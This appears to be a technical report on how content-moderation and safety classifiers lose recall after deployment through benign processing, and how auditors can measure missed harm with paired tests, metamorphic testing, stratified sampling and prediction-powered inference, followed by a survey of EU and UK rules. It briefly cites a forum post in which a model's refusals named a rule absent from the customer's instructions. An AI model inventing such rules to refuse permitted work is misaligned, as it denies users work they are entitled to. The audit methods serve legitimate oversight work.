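Leong also tried to make the system repair itself after an alarm. The method, conformal prediction, gives each prompt a set of plausible labels instead of a single verdict, and abstains if the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe" or neither. The set is meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. When traffic changes, the method gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new prompts. A second model, trained to tell old prompts from new ones, measures the resemblance.

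For three of the four classifiers, the second model separated old examples from new ones perfectly, so every old example got the minimum weight. Equal weights amount to no adjustment, and the software gave no warning. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard 3's label sets contained the true label 17.5% of the time without the adjustment and 19% with it. For the remaining classifier, the figure rose from 39.5% to 78.5%. The test was unusually hard because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful. Compressing each prompt's internal representation to 32 numbers made the method work again for both guard models on one set of prompts, but Leong did not measure whether this also works on the paraphrases.

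### Estimating accuracy without labels

Score monitors only detect change. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, tried to estimate a classifier's current accuracy from labelled examples from before deployment and unlabelled ones from afterwards.

Their method, average thresholded confidence, starts from the classifier's error rate on the old labelled items. If that rate is 10%, the team finds the confidence level that 10% of those items fall below, say 0.7. It then measures what share of new items fall below 0.7. If the share is 16%, the estimated accuracy is 84%. The low-confidence items don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong, as long as the number of low-confidence items still matches the number of errors.

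On photographs of everyday objects with artificial blur, noise and similar damage, the estimates were typically within 3 to 5 percentage points of the true accuracy. Using average confidence as the estimate usually produced errors two to three times as large. On the Civil Comments collection, the method's error was about 7 points, compared with 11 for average confidence. The method did worst when the new pictures showed subtypes missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar breeds of animal, with errors of about 7 to 18 points.

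Even the best of these results is far too coarse to detect a drop in recall when harm is rare. When recall falls from 90% to 23% in the example, accuracy falls only from 98.99% to 98.92%, because the classifier still handles nearly all the harmless items correctly. An accuracy estimate with an error of one percentage point could not detect that 0.07-point change. The method might be useful on channels where harm is common, or for a classifier that sees only suspicious items passed on by an earlier filter.

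Confident errors are a deeper problem. If a threat's transcript has lost every threatening word, the classifier confidently labels it harmless, and the method counts that label as probably correct. Garg and colleagues describe a related failure in a simplified model with one reliable feature and one that only tends to accompany the right answer. If the strongest values of the reliable feature disappear from the new data, the method can overestimate accuracy. Benign degradation often weakens reliable evidence in much the same way.

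They also prove that no method can work for every kind of change. Unlabelled traffic contains the inputs but doesn't show which are harmful. If high scores become rarer among voice messages, people may be sending fewer threats, or the transcripts may be losing them. The scores fit both explanations, but the classifier is failing only in the second. Operators can work out accuracy only if they assume enough about the change to determine how likely each new input is to be harmful.

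For benign degradation, an operator can sometimes justify assuming that users' behaviour has not changed. If only the codec changed, a 74% overnight fall in high threat scores probably does not mean that users became less threatening. A sudden fall that coincides with a software release and affects only the channel that the release touched is therefore much stronger evidence of classifier degradation than the same fall spread over six months.

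### When the label-free signals stay flat

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared monitors that use labels with monitors that don't, on the same classifier. They trained the classifier on older Civil Comments data, tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017, and set an alarm level for each monitor. About half of the test comments were toxic, so misses should have been much easier to see than in ordinary traffic.

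| Monitor | Change | Alarm |
|---|---:|---|
| General difference in wording (0 to 1) | 0.078 | No |
| Average uncertainty | +0.007 | No |
| Average toxicity score | −0.001 | No |
| Share of comments flagged | −0.1 points | No |
| Share of comments with identity attacks | +3.3 points | Yes |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | +1.2 points | Yes |

None of the four monitors that work without labels raised an alert, and the two that did relied on human annotations. An operator without labels would have had no warning that misses had risen from about 6.5% to 7.7% of all comments.

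Label-free monitors can still catch larger changes. Xin and colleagues trained the classifier on one collection of comments and tested it on another, much harder one. Recall was only 71%, and the monitors for uncertainty, average score and flag volume all raised alarms. The wording monitor did not, even though the collections came from different sources, because its reading of 0.28 was just under the chosen limit of 0.30.

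Both experiments involved changes in what people wrote rather than damage to the input. But readings are, if anything, more likely to stay flat when benign degradation affects rare harmful items, because the harmless comments may not change at all.

The second half of *DriftGuard* retrains the classifier on 800 recent examples, 35% of them toxic comments that the model had scored low. This raised recall from 84.5% to 87.8% on the 2017 comments and from 71% to 85% on the harder collection. Part of the gain may come from the threshold, which the researchers reset on recent data for the retrained model but not for the original. They also report that their selection beat a random choice of examples, but the figures are inconsistent. Recall and the share of missed comments imply that half of the 2017 test comments were toxic in one case and a third in the other, although the test set was supposedly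 the same. Selecting examples this way also requires someone to first label comments that the model passed.

### Failures that became public

The best-known case of a safety system that malfunctioned for months comes from Facebook. *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* (Heath, 2022) reports on an internal document that described a "massive ranking failure". In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The system was distributing posts that outside fact-checkers had marked as dubious when it should have suppressed them, raising their views by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the root cause at first. Over six months, the fault exposed up to half of all News Feed views to what the document called "integrity risks".

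*Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (Protocol, 2022) reports that the bug dated from 2019, about two years before anyone noticed its effect. The fault was in ranking, which acts on judgements already made. Fact-checkers had already identified the posts, so damaged input to a classifier was not the cause. The engineers could probably see the problem because the fact-checkers' labels let them count views of posts already known to be dubious, whereas nobody has such a list of the harmful posts that a classifier has missed.

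In the other well-documented case, outside researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found known child abuse images on Twitter in 2023 (Techdirt, *Research Shows Twitter Was Missing Known Child Sex Abuse Material*, 2023). Large platforms normally catch such images with PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching tool. Catholic News Agency reports that the researchers found more than 40 matches in a small set of Twitter data. David Thiel, who co-wrote the research, called this kind of screening one of the most basic protections and said it "did not seem to be working".

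The cause is unclear. Twitter told the researchers that the databases contain some false matches, which its staff filter out by hand. Techdirt points out that the company had dismissed nearly the whole team that handled the problem. Compression is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers found the images with PhotoDNA themselves. If Twitter's processing had damaged the images too much for PhotoDNA to recognize, the researchers' search would have failed too.

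No public report seems to trace a moderation failure to benign degradation. Such failures may be rare, or small enough that nobody investigates. But few reports would exist even if the failures were common, since an operator has to notice a failure, find its cause and decide to publish it. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence about how often they happen.

### When someone else runs the classifier

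Many operators buy moderation or a guarded language model as a service, so they can also miss changes that the provider makes to its classifier. If flags on voice messages fall in the week that an operator switches codecs, the operator may attribute the drop to the codec even if the provider changed its classifier in the same week.

Public documentation rarely lets an outsider connect a published safety evaluation to the system that customers actually use. To do so, an outsider would need to know the exact version that the company evaluated, see an identifier in the service's replies that reveals which version produced them, and have a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reviewed seven companies that develop models and six that host them. None of the 13 supplied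 all three.

The paper adds four small experiments on live services. Behaviour differed between services offering the same model, DeepSeek V3, and between languages within one service. It could also vary over 30 days of repeated tests, even with settings meant to remove randomness. The researchers could not attribute these differences to any specific cause without a documented link to a particular version.

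*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about nine developers and seven hosting companies. Eight of the nine developers publish release notes, but only two mark the changes that affect safety. Only Anthropic named the fixed version it had evaluated, and even then an outsider could not verify that the service was running that version. One person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence, so individual scores may be debatable, but no developer provided a complete link between the version it evaluated and the version it was running.

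Their definition of a silent update includes an undisclosed change to a safety classifier, even if the language model behind it stays the same. Customers of the same model can also get different behaviour depending on the host, because Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. *The name is not the model*, a forum post, compared one model offered through two routes and found that about one refusal in ten on one route cited a rule that was not in the customer's instructions. This never happened on the other route, and the customer could not tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer had added it.

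An operator can detect some of these changes by sending the same items through the system repeatedly. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes tracking

change = the share of test items whose outcome differs between two versions of the system.

An operator can run the same set of items through the system before and after an update and count how many outcomes change. This needs no labels, because it compares each item only with itself. Harmful material is rare in ordinary traffic, but the operator can fill the set with it. If 30 of 1,000 outcomes change, the rate of change is 3%. Some of the 30 may be corrections and others new misses, so a person has to look at them.

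The test covers only the steps that the items go through. If a new codec ruined the transcripts of voice messages, a set of threats stored as text would show no change. The test would detect the damage only if the items entered the system as recordings, at the same point as users' messages.

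## How can an auditor measure missed harm after deployment?

An auditor can run items already known to be harmful through the live system, first intact and then after ordinary compression, transcription, paraphrase or format conversion, and count how many the classifier catches only when intact. This test covers only the harms and alterations the auditor thought to include. To find other missed harm, people have to label a sample of the traffic that the classifier passed. Because harm is rare, this takes thousands or hundreds of thousands of labels, depending on how the sample is chosen.

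### Listing the conversions

Before testing anything, the auditor lists every step that changes an item between the user and the classifier, with its current version or setting. For voice messages in an imaginary chat app, the list might look like this:

| Step | Version or setting | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Phone encodes the recording | App 8.2, Opus, 16 kbit/s | Faint or noisy speech |
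| Server converts the file | 16 kHz, first channel only | A speaker on the other channel |
| Speech recognizer writes a transcript | Model of 3 March | Misheard words, tone of voice |
| Software shortens the transcript | First 512 tokens | The end of long messages |
| Classifier scores the text | Version 14, threshold 0.5 | |
| Parser reads the score | "Safe" if there is no score | The verdict itself |

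The auditor should list the processing steps for each channel separately, because a photograph sent from a phone may go through different software than the same photograph uploaded in a browser. The list should also include each channel's share of traffic and any exceptions, such as a file size above which the system skips moderation.

Documentation goes out of date, so the list is worth checking with a marked item. The auditor might send a harmless recording of a voice counting upwards, one number per second, and then read the text that reached the classifier. If the text stops at 30, some step cut off the rest. The auditor can check long documents the same way, using harmless numbered sentences.

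### Paired tests

A seeded item is a test item of known label that an auditor sends through the live system to see whether the system flags it. Suppose an auditor has 400 harmful items and makes a degraded copy of each by ordinary means, such as forwarding a photograph through another chat app. Both versions enter the system at the same point as users' items. The results might be:

| | Copy flagged | Copy missed | Total |
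|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original flagged | 294 | 66 | 360 |
| Original missed | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Recall is 90% on the originals and 75% on the copies. With b detections lost, c gained and n pairs,

loss = (b − c) / n = (66 − 6) / 400 = 15 percentage points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(72 − 9) / 400 = 2 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so the true loss is probably between 11 and 19 points.

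McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether chance alone could explain such a result. If the damage made no difference, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 60 / √72 = 7.1,

and chance produces a value beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time. The 328 pairs whose verdict stayed the same do not enter the calculation.

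Pairing reduces the number of items needed because the original and the copy are equally hard to judge apart from the damage. If the auditor had compared 400 originals with copies of 400 different items, the interval would have run from 10 to 20 points. Matching the paired test's precision would have taken about 705 items in each group, or 1,410 in all. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether making a language model more efficient has made it less accurate. In the paper's typical case, where accuracy is about 50% and a tenth of the answers flip, ignoring the pairing would overstate the variance about fivefold.

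Kübler and colleagues also note that a language model can answer the same input differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests it processes at the same time. An auditor should therefore send the originals twice. If 3% of verdicts change between two identical runs, this variation is enough to explain a similar rate of changes between originals and copies.

The number of pairs needed depends on the flips in both directions as well as on the net loss. These are approximate numbers for an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% level:

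| Detections lost | Detections gained | Net loss | Pairs needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16.5% | 1.5% | 15 points | 60 |
| 6% | 1% | 5 points | 220 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 470 |

The 400 pairs in the example are more than enough to show that recall fell, but the auditor needs them to estimate the size of the drop.

The "mid-p" version of McNemar's test suits small audits better than the traditional exact version. With 9 detections lost and 2 gained, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.065, above the usual 0.05 cut-off, while the mid-p version gives 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) recommend the mid-p version in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. Its false alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they tested, whereas the exact version was so conservative that it missed real differences.

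The auditor must choose items without regard to the classifier's verdict. An archive of removed posts is a poor source because the classifier flagged most of them. An altered copy of a flagged post can only lose a detection, so even random variation in the verdicts would look like damage from the alteration.

A parallel test on harmless items shows whether the damage also causes false alarms. It needs more items, because 400 would produce only about four false alarms at a 1% false positive rate. Several thousand would be better, and harmless items are easy to collect.

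Other parts of a live system can also distort a paired test. If moderators remove the original and add its hash to a block list, hash matching may catch the copy, and the auditor would wrongly credit the classifier. The auditor can guard against this by randomizing which version is sent first and recording which component made each decision. The items should be sent between test accounts so that users don't receive threatening messages and moderators don't report staged threats to the police.

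Some damage occurs inside the system and affects every upload, so a clean version can't reach the classifier through an upload. The auditor then has to give it to the classifier directly. For a voice message, the clean version would be a transcript typed by a person.

### Metamorphic testing

Paired tests belong to a wider method that software engineers call metamorphic testing. Engineers often need to test a program without knowing the correct output for each input. They may still know how two outputs should relate. If an alteration T should not matter, then

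verdict(T(x)) = verdict(x),

and any item that breaks this rule, called a metamorphic relation, reveals an error in at least one of the two verdicts. A person still has to decide which verdict is wrong.

*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to five commercial moderation services and one published model. Depending on the service and the category of harm, the services had flagged between 33 and 99 of 100 unaltered clips. The researchers altered only these flagged clips, in ways that should not have changed the verdict. On average, the services then missed between 17% and 51% of the altered versions. Three people checked 2,000 pairs and gave the altered clips a mean toxicity rating of 4.91 out of 5, so the harm had survived the changes.

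Wang and colleagues modelled the alterations on what people do to avoid moderation, so those percentages do not estimate accidental losses. Their measure also counts only lost detections. In the example above, it would give 18% (66 out of 360) instead of a net loss of 15 points. The method works just as well with the conversions on an auditor's list.

Metamorphic testing is especially useful on live traffic if the platform still has the original uploads. The auditor runs the classifier on the original and processed versions of each item, and people review only the items that it flags in the original version but passes after processing. In the earlier case of a million items, where processing cut recall from 90% to 23%, about 670 harmful items would be in that group. Even if 2,000 harmless items also changed from flagged to passed, one in four reviewed items would be harmful, compared with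 one in 1,285 among unflagged items chosen at random. The comparison can't find harm that the classifier misses in both versions.

### Sampling what the classifier passed

Finding those remaining misses means looking through unflagged traffic. If prevalence is 0.1% and the false positive rate is 1%, a random sample contains very few of them:

| True recall | Missed harm in 10,000 unflagged items | Labels needed to estimate the rate of missed harm within 20% |
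|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 1 | 950,000 |
| 61% | 4 | 240,000 |
| 23% | 8 | 120,000 |

The last column uses the formula from *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) for a 95% chance of reaching that precision. It agrees with a rule of thumb in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube measures rule-breaking videos. Under that rule, an error of at most 20% requires finding roughly 100 violations.

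To calculate recall, the auditor also needs the number of harmful items flagged, which is easy to estimate by reviewing a sample of flags. Suppose the classifier has flagged 610 harmful items in a million, and reviewers find four missed ones among 10,000 unflagged items. That scales up to about 396 misses and a recall of 61%. Because the estimate of misses rests on only four items, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 38% to 85%.

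A sample of this size can still detect very low recall. An auditor who finds five or more missed items among 10,000 has good reason to worry, because this would happen in fewer than 1% of samples if recall were 90%, but in 89% if recall were 23%.

A platform that never does this may overlook how much harm its classifier misses. For example, Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter that classified nearly 95% of online comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

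### Sampling where misses are likely

The auditor can find many more misses with the same number of labels by sampling some groups of items more heavily. Missed harm tends to score just below the threshold, or to get a high score from a second, independent model. In this example, a second model sorts the 989,400 unflagged items, of which 390 are harmful, and people label 10,000 of them:

| Second model's score | Unflagged items | Missed harm | Labels | Expected finds | Each find counts as |
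|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 10,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 3.3 | 30 |
| Low | 889,400 | 40 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 178 |

The last column corrects for the uneven sampling. If a group (statisticians say stratum) h contains N_h items and people label n_h of them, each harmful item they find stands for N_h / n_h items:

estimated missed harm = Σ (N_h / n_h) × (harmful items found in h).

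This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, because people supply all the labels. A good model makes it more precise. Here the standard error falls from about 195 missed items with random sampling to about 105. Random sampling would need three and a half times as many labels to be that precise.

Wei and colleagues estimated how many personal attacks remained visible in six Reddit communities. In the politics community, they estimated that moderators had removed at most 10% of them. Sorting comments into eight groups by a model's score reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, even though the model was trained on a different community. They recommend using groups of equal size and labeling a small pilot sample from each to find where more labels would help most.

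Pinterest uses similar sampling to measure daily what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that using risk scores to choose the sample yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations per label. But in the paper's simulation, a very strong preference for high scores produced an interval nearly three times as wide as a moderate preference did, because a few violations with low scores then carried enormous weight in the estimate.

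The auditor also needs to sample by channel. If voice messages are 2% of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 items includes only about 200 of them, too few to reveal much about a faulty speech recognizer. The auditor can instead label 3,000 voice messages and give each a smaller weight in the platform-wide estimate.

### When both models are blind

The estimate is weakest for the bottom row of the table, where a sample of 5,000 labeled items contains on average 0.2 misses, and four samples out of five contain none. When a sample contains none, the estimate leaves out that group's 40 misses, and the usual formula adds no uncertainty for the group. Liu describes the same problem at YouTube, where standard confidence intervals were too narrow when low-scoring groups contained few violations.

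Benign degradation can make this much worse. Suppose a speech recognizer garbles the decisive words, and the second model reads the same transcripts as the first. Of the 390 missed items, 290 might now score low and only 50 high. The standard error of the same sampling plan would rise to about 230, higher than a random sample's. An auditor who skipped the low-scoring group to reduce labeling would report about 100 missed items instead of 390.

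A second model is therefore more useful if it does not share the first one's input, for example if it listens to the recording instead of reading the transcript. Even then, the auditor needs to sample some low-scoring items. Liu suggests choosing 10% to 50% of the sample at random from all traffic. At 10%, no item can count more than ten times as much as it would in a purely random sample. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the risk score in a simulation that kept low-scoring items in the sample, the estimates stayed accurate on average, but the intervals became 27% to 63% wider.

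Combining groups with score-based sampling inside each group gives some further protection. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested this on six datasets. On a small set of breast cancer data, sampling by score alone was slightly less efficient than random sampling, because the scores were a poor guide to errors, while the combination was 1.65 times as efficient. On one set of handwritten digits, however, sampling by score alone was clearly better than the combination.

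Even a well-planned sample may turn up too few harmful cases for a precise estimate. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reviewed flagged and unflagged transcripts from each benchmark to measure how many flaws its scanner caught. The target of 100 confirmed flaws was hard to reach, which left wide intervals around the result. An auditor in that position should report the interval and avoid drawing conclusions from the central estimate.

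### Correcting cheap labels with a few human ones

A language model can label far more items than people can, but when harm is rare, many of the violations it reports can be false. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. Items that the deployed classifier did not flag contain even less harm, so most of the violations reported among them would be false.

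One remedy is for people to review everything that the labelling model marks as harmful. In the example with 61% recall, 100,000 unflagged items contain about 39 misses. A labelling model with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would mark about 35 of them, along with about 100 harmless items. Reviewers could then confirm the 35 misses by labelling about 135 items, whereas they would have to label nearly 90,000 randomly sampled items to find as many. They would still need to check a random sample of the remaining items, because the model may have missed more harm than its developers believe.

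Prediction-powered inference is a more general remedy. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the model's average label on a large set of items and subtract its average error on a small random sample that people have also labelled:

estimate = mean(model labels, all items) − mean(model label − human label, checked items).

For example, a language model labels all 10,000 high-scoring items in the table above and marks 3.0% as harmful. People then check a random sample of 1,000. In this sample, the model marked 30 items as harmful and people marked 25, so the model's rate is too high by 0.5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 2.5%, or 250 items.

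Using the model's labels as well as the human ones narrows the interval. Suppose those totals reflect seven false alarms by the model and two harmful items it missed. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then about 30 items, compared with 49 from the 1,000 human labels alone. Reaching 30 without the model would take about 2,700 human labels.

However, this simple version is less precise than the human labels alone if the model and the human reviewers disagree about more items than there are harmful ones, which easily happens when harm is very rare. A later version multiplies the model's labels by a factor λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 ignores the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains right on average for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, and that a suitable λ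 makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend the method to recall, false positive rate and AUC. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels to plan for.

Skipping the correction can make the estimate seriously wrong. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes a test on 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts had judged 52.5% of them unsafe, but the labelling model's estimate was 65.5%. More model labels would not have reduced this error, because it came from bias rather than chance.

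People should also check separate samples of clean and degraded items, because a correction measured on one kind can be wrong for the other. Suppose a labelling model recognizes 95% of harm in clean transcripts but only 70% in garbled ones, and an auditor measures its recall only on clean transcripts. If the deployed classifier missed 100 threats in each kind, the labelling model finds 95 and 70 of them. Dividing both by 0.95 gives 100 and 74, so the classifier appears to have missed fewer threats in garbled transcripts when it missed the same number in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real example from a comparison of two language models on biology questions. The model grading the answers judged one of them much more accurately than the other, and applying the same correction to both led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was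 better.

### What makes a test realistic

Damage captured from real use is better evidence than simulated damage. To capture it, the auditor sends items from ordinary phones over ordinary connections and saves what reaches the classifier. Simulation takes less work and is easier to repeat, but its designer has to guess the settings. For example, a test that compresses each picture once at quality 75 would miss the effect of an app that resizes the picture first and a server that compresses it again. As a good compromise, the auditor can capture a few hundred pairs of original and received items, simulate the same damage on those originals, and check that the classifier's scores fall by similar amounts. If they do, the auditor can use the simulation to produce the rest of the test set.

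The auditor also has to weight each level of damage by how often it occurs. Suppose mild damage lowers recall by 2 points, moderate damage by 10 and severe damage by 40. The simple average is about 17 points. If 80% of traffic has mild damage, 15% moderate and 5% severe, the weighted loss is about 5 points.

Strictly, the weights should describe harmful items, not all traffic. If threats come mostly from noisy voice channels, so that 50% have mild damage, 30% moderate and 20% severe, the loss is 12 points. Flagged items give a rough idea of this mix but understate the share with severe damage, because the classifier misses more of those. To correct for this, the auditor can divide the number of harmful items flagged at each damage level by the recall measured at that level.

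Reviewers should assign labels from the original recording or picture, without seeing the classifier's verdict. A reviewer who reads only a garbled transcript will miss the same threat as the classifier, and the test will count the classifier's mistake as correct. When users see the degraded copy, reviewers should examine it too and drop the pair if the harm is no longer recognizable. They need to do this for every pair, because checking only the 66 lost detections would remove some of the classifier's failures while leaving similar items among its successes.

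In many countries it is a crime to possess child abuse images, even to test a filter, so only organizations with legal permission can run tests with them. Other auditors can test hash matching with harmless images. They add the hashes of a few ordinary photographs to a test list, send re-encoded copies through the platform, and count the matches. This shows whether hash matching still works after the platform processes an image, but not whether a classifier can detect new material.

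### When to repeat the audit and what to report

A new audit is due whenever anything on the list of conversions changes, including a codec, an image size, a speech recognizer, a translation system, a length limit, a prompt template, the classifier or its threshold. The best time is while the old version is still available, so the team can run the same items through both. Pinterest runs both versions when it replaces the model whose scores guide its sampling, and checks that they lead to the same estimate.

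Suppliers may change their services without notice, so it is also worth running a smaller test at regular intervals, and an extra one when a drift monitor raises an alarm. Frequent testing increases the risk of false alarms. With weekly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines model labels with a few human ones in a way that controls the overall false alarm rate however often the team checks. When an alert occurs at Pinterest, the labelling model relabels the same items, and experts examine those with the most influence on the estimate before anyone treats the change as real.

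Readers of an audit report need enough detail to judge the result and to repeat the test later:

- the version and settings of every step, the date, and the share of traffic in each channel;
- recall on originals and on degraded copies, with the number of pairs, the detections lost and gained, and the 95% interval;
- the false positive rate on both versions of the harmless items;
- the same results for each channel and language, including those with too few items for a firm conclusion;
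- the share of items for which the system returned no verdict, and how it treated them;
- the number of unflagged items that people labelled, how the auditor chose them, how many were harmful, and the resulting estimate of missed harm with its interval;
- who or what assigned the labels, from which version of the item, and how often human reviewers disagreed with each other or with a labelling model.

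## What do laws and standards require operators to check?

None of the main laws in the EU, the UK or US states seems to require platforms to measure how much harmful content their classifiers miss. Regulators ask more about false alarms, which operators can count from the content they flag. A British accreditation scheme comes closest to testing for benign degradation, with a draft question on how image resolution, bitrate and similar properties affect detection. A developer could apparently leave that question unanswered and still pass.

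### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on how online services handle illegal content. According to the European Commission, services have had to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year since February 2024. The largest platforms must do so twice a year. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

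Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Wei and colleagues point out that the DSA does not define accuracy or specify which items to measure it on or who decides the correct labels. A platform can therefore choose among very different figures.

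The table applies four of them to the earlier example, in which 1,000 of a million items are harmful and processing damage cuts recall from 90% to 23%. It assumes that the platform removes everything it flags and that users get a tenth of the wrongful removals reversed.

| Published figure | Before damage | After damage | A classifier that flags nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of all verdicts that are wrong | 1.01% | 1.08% | 0.10% |
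| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Share of removals reversed on appeal | 9.2% | 9.8% | No removals |
| Share of harmful items missed | 10% | 77% | 100% |

Only the last row of the table shows the damage. A classifier that flags nothing scores ten times better on the first row's measure than one that catches 90% of harm.

Outsiders can learn little from appeals, as Meta's public figures show. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy used those figures to investigate why Meta's enforcement actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter of late 2024, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so Meta was probably removing more posts that broke no rules. Davy could not calculate precision because many people never appeal. Recall is even harder to estimate, because these appeals concern only posts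 that Meta caught. Davy considers the accuracy figures that platforms have so far published under Article 15 essentially meaningless.

Article 42 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to break their accuracy indicators down by official EU language. This could expose some of the gaps described earlier, but only if the indicators count missed harm. Roblox's voice model misses far more harmful speech in Czech than in English even when its false positive rate is the same in both, so a report that gave only false positive rates would not show the gap. The breakdown also need not cover Arabic, which Ye and colleagues' production model transcribed much worse than English, because Arabic is not an official EU language. The article does not require separate figures for voice messages, screenshots or other channels either, so a platform can average poor results from one channel with better results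 from others.

Article 37 of the DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Zornetta (2026) calls this one of the DSA's most significant innovations, because outsiders have long been unable to verify what platforms disclose. But an auditor can confirm that a platform calculated its reversal rate correctly without learning anything about the harmful content it missed. Davy found that the first audit reports hardly address how to measure whether moderation works.

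Davy sees more promise in two other parts of the law. The largest platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, and regulators could demand recall figures as evidence when a platform claims that its moderation reduces those risks. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data, which could include unpublished recall estimates. It is too early to tell what such requests will produce.

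### The EU AI Act

The AI Act describes benign degradation better than the DSA does, but its relevant duties don't cover most moderation classifiers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle, including when errors or inconsistencies arise in their operating environment. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to collect and analyse performance data after release. Together, these duties would give a provider reason to check whether a change such as a new codec had halved its system's recall.

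Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. The National Law Review adds credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Social media moderation is not one of these fields. The same model might count as high-risk when used for another purpose, for example if an employer used a voice classifier to evaluate call-centre staff.

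Even providers of high-risk systems have more time to comply with the EU AI Act. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

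### Britain's codes of practice

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom writes codes of practice for online services. A company that follows the relevant measures in these codes counts as complying with the duties they cover, though it may use other measures if it can show that they work.

In 2026, Ofcom fast-tracked a measure on intimate images shared without consent. The June 2026 draft of its consolidated code recommends that certain services use perceptual hash matching to find copies of these images, with settings that strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". Providers should consider the risk on their service, the share of matches that are false, and how well they identify false matches. They should review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record.

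The code mentions recall but does not require providers to measure it. Moderators have to check a suitable proportion of the matches, but this check does not cover copies that the software failed to match. Ofcom's draft guidance recommends more human review when the settings favour recall, because more of the matches will be false.

The code leaves a larger gap for video. If a provider's hash collection does not support perceptual matching for video, the code accepts cryptographic matching, and the balance between precision and recall no longer applies. Re-encoding a video completely changes its cryptographic hash, so a provider could follow the code and still miss nearly every copy that an app had recompressed before the check.

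On 16 November 2026, Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) added a recommendation that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified child abuse images. Hash matching can't do this, so providers will need classifiers. The minister Ian Murray laid the new code before Parliament the same day (Murray, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). If Parliament approves, the rules will take effect in February 2027 and cover only content that users share publicly (Martin, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, 2026).

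Ofcom has generally avoided numerical targets for detection tools. Smith (2025) observed in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* that Ofcom's earlier proposals described how companies should evaluate and configure these tools but set no concrete limits on performance. The trade association techUK also reports that when Ofcom reviewed services' risk assessments, many gave little detail on how the companies tested their moderation.

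### An accreditation scheme that asks about input quality

Ofcom can also order a company to use accredited technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). To be accredited, a product must meet the government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*, published on 4 September 2026.

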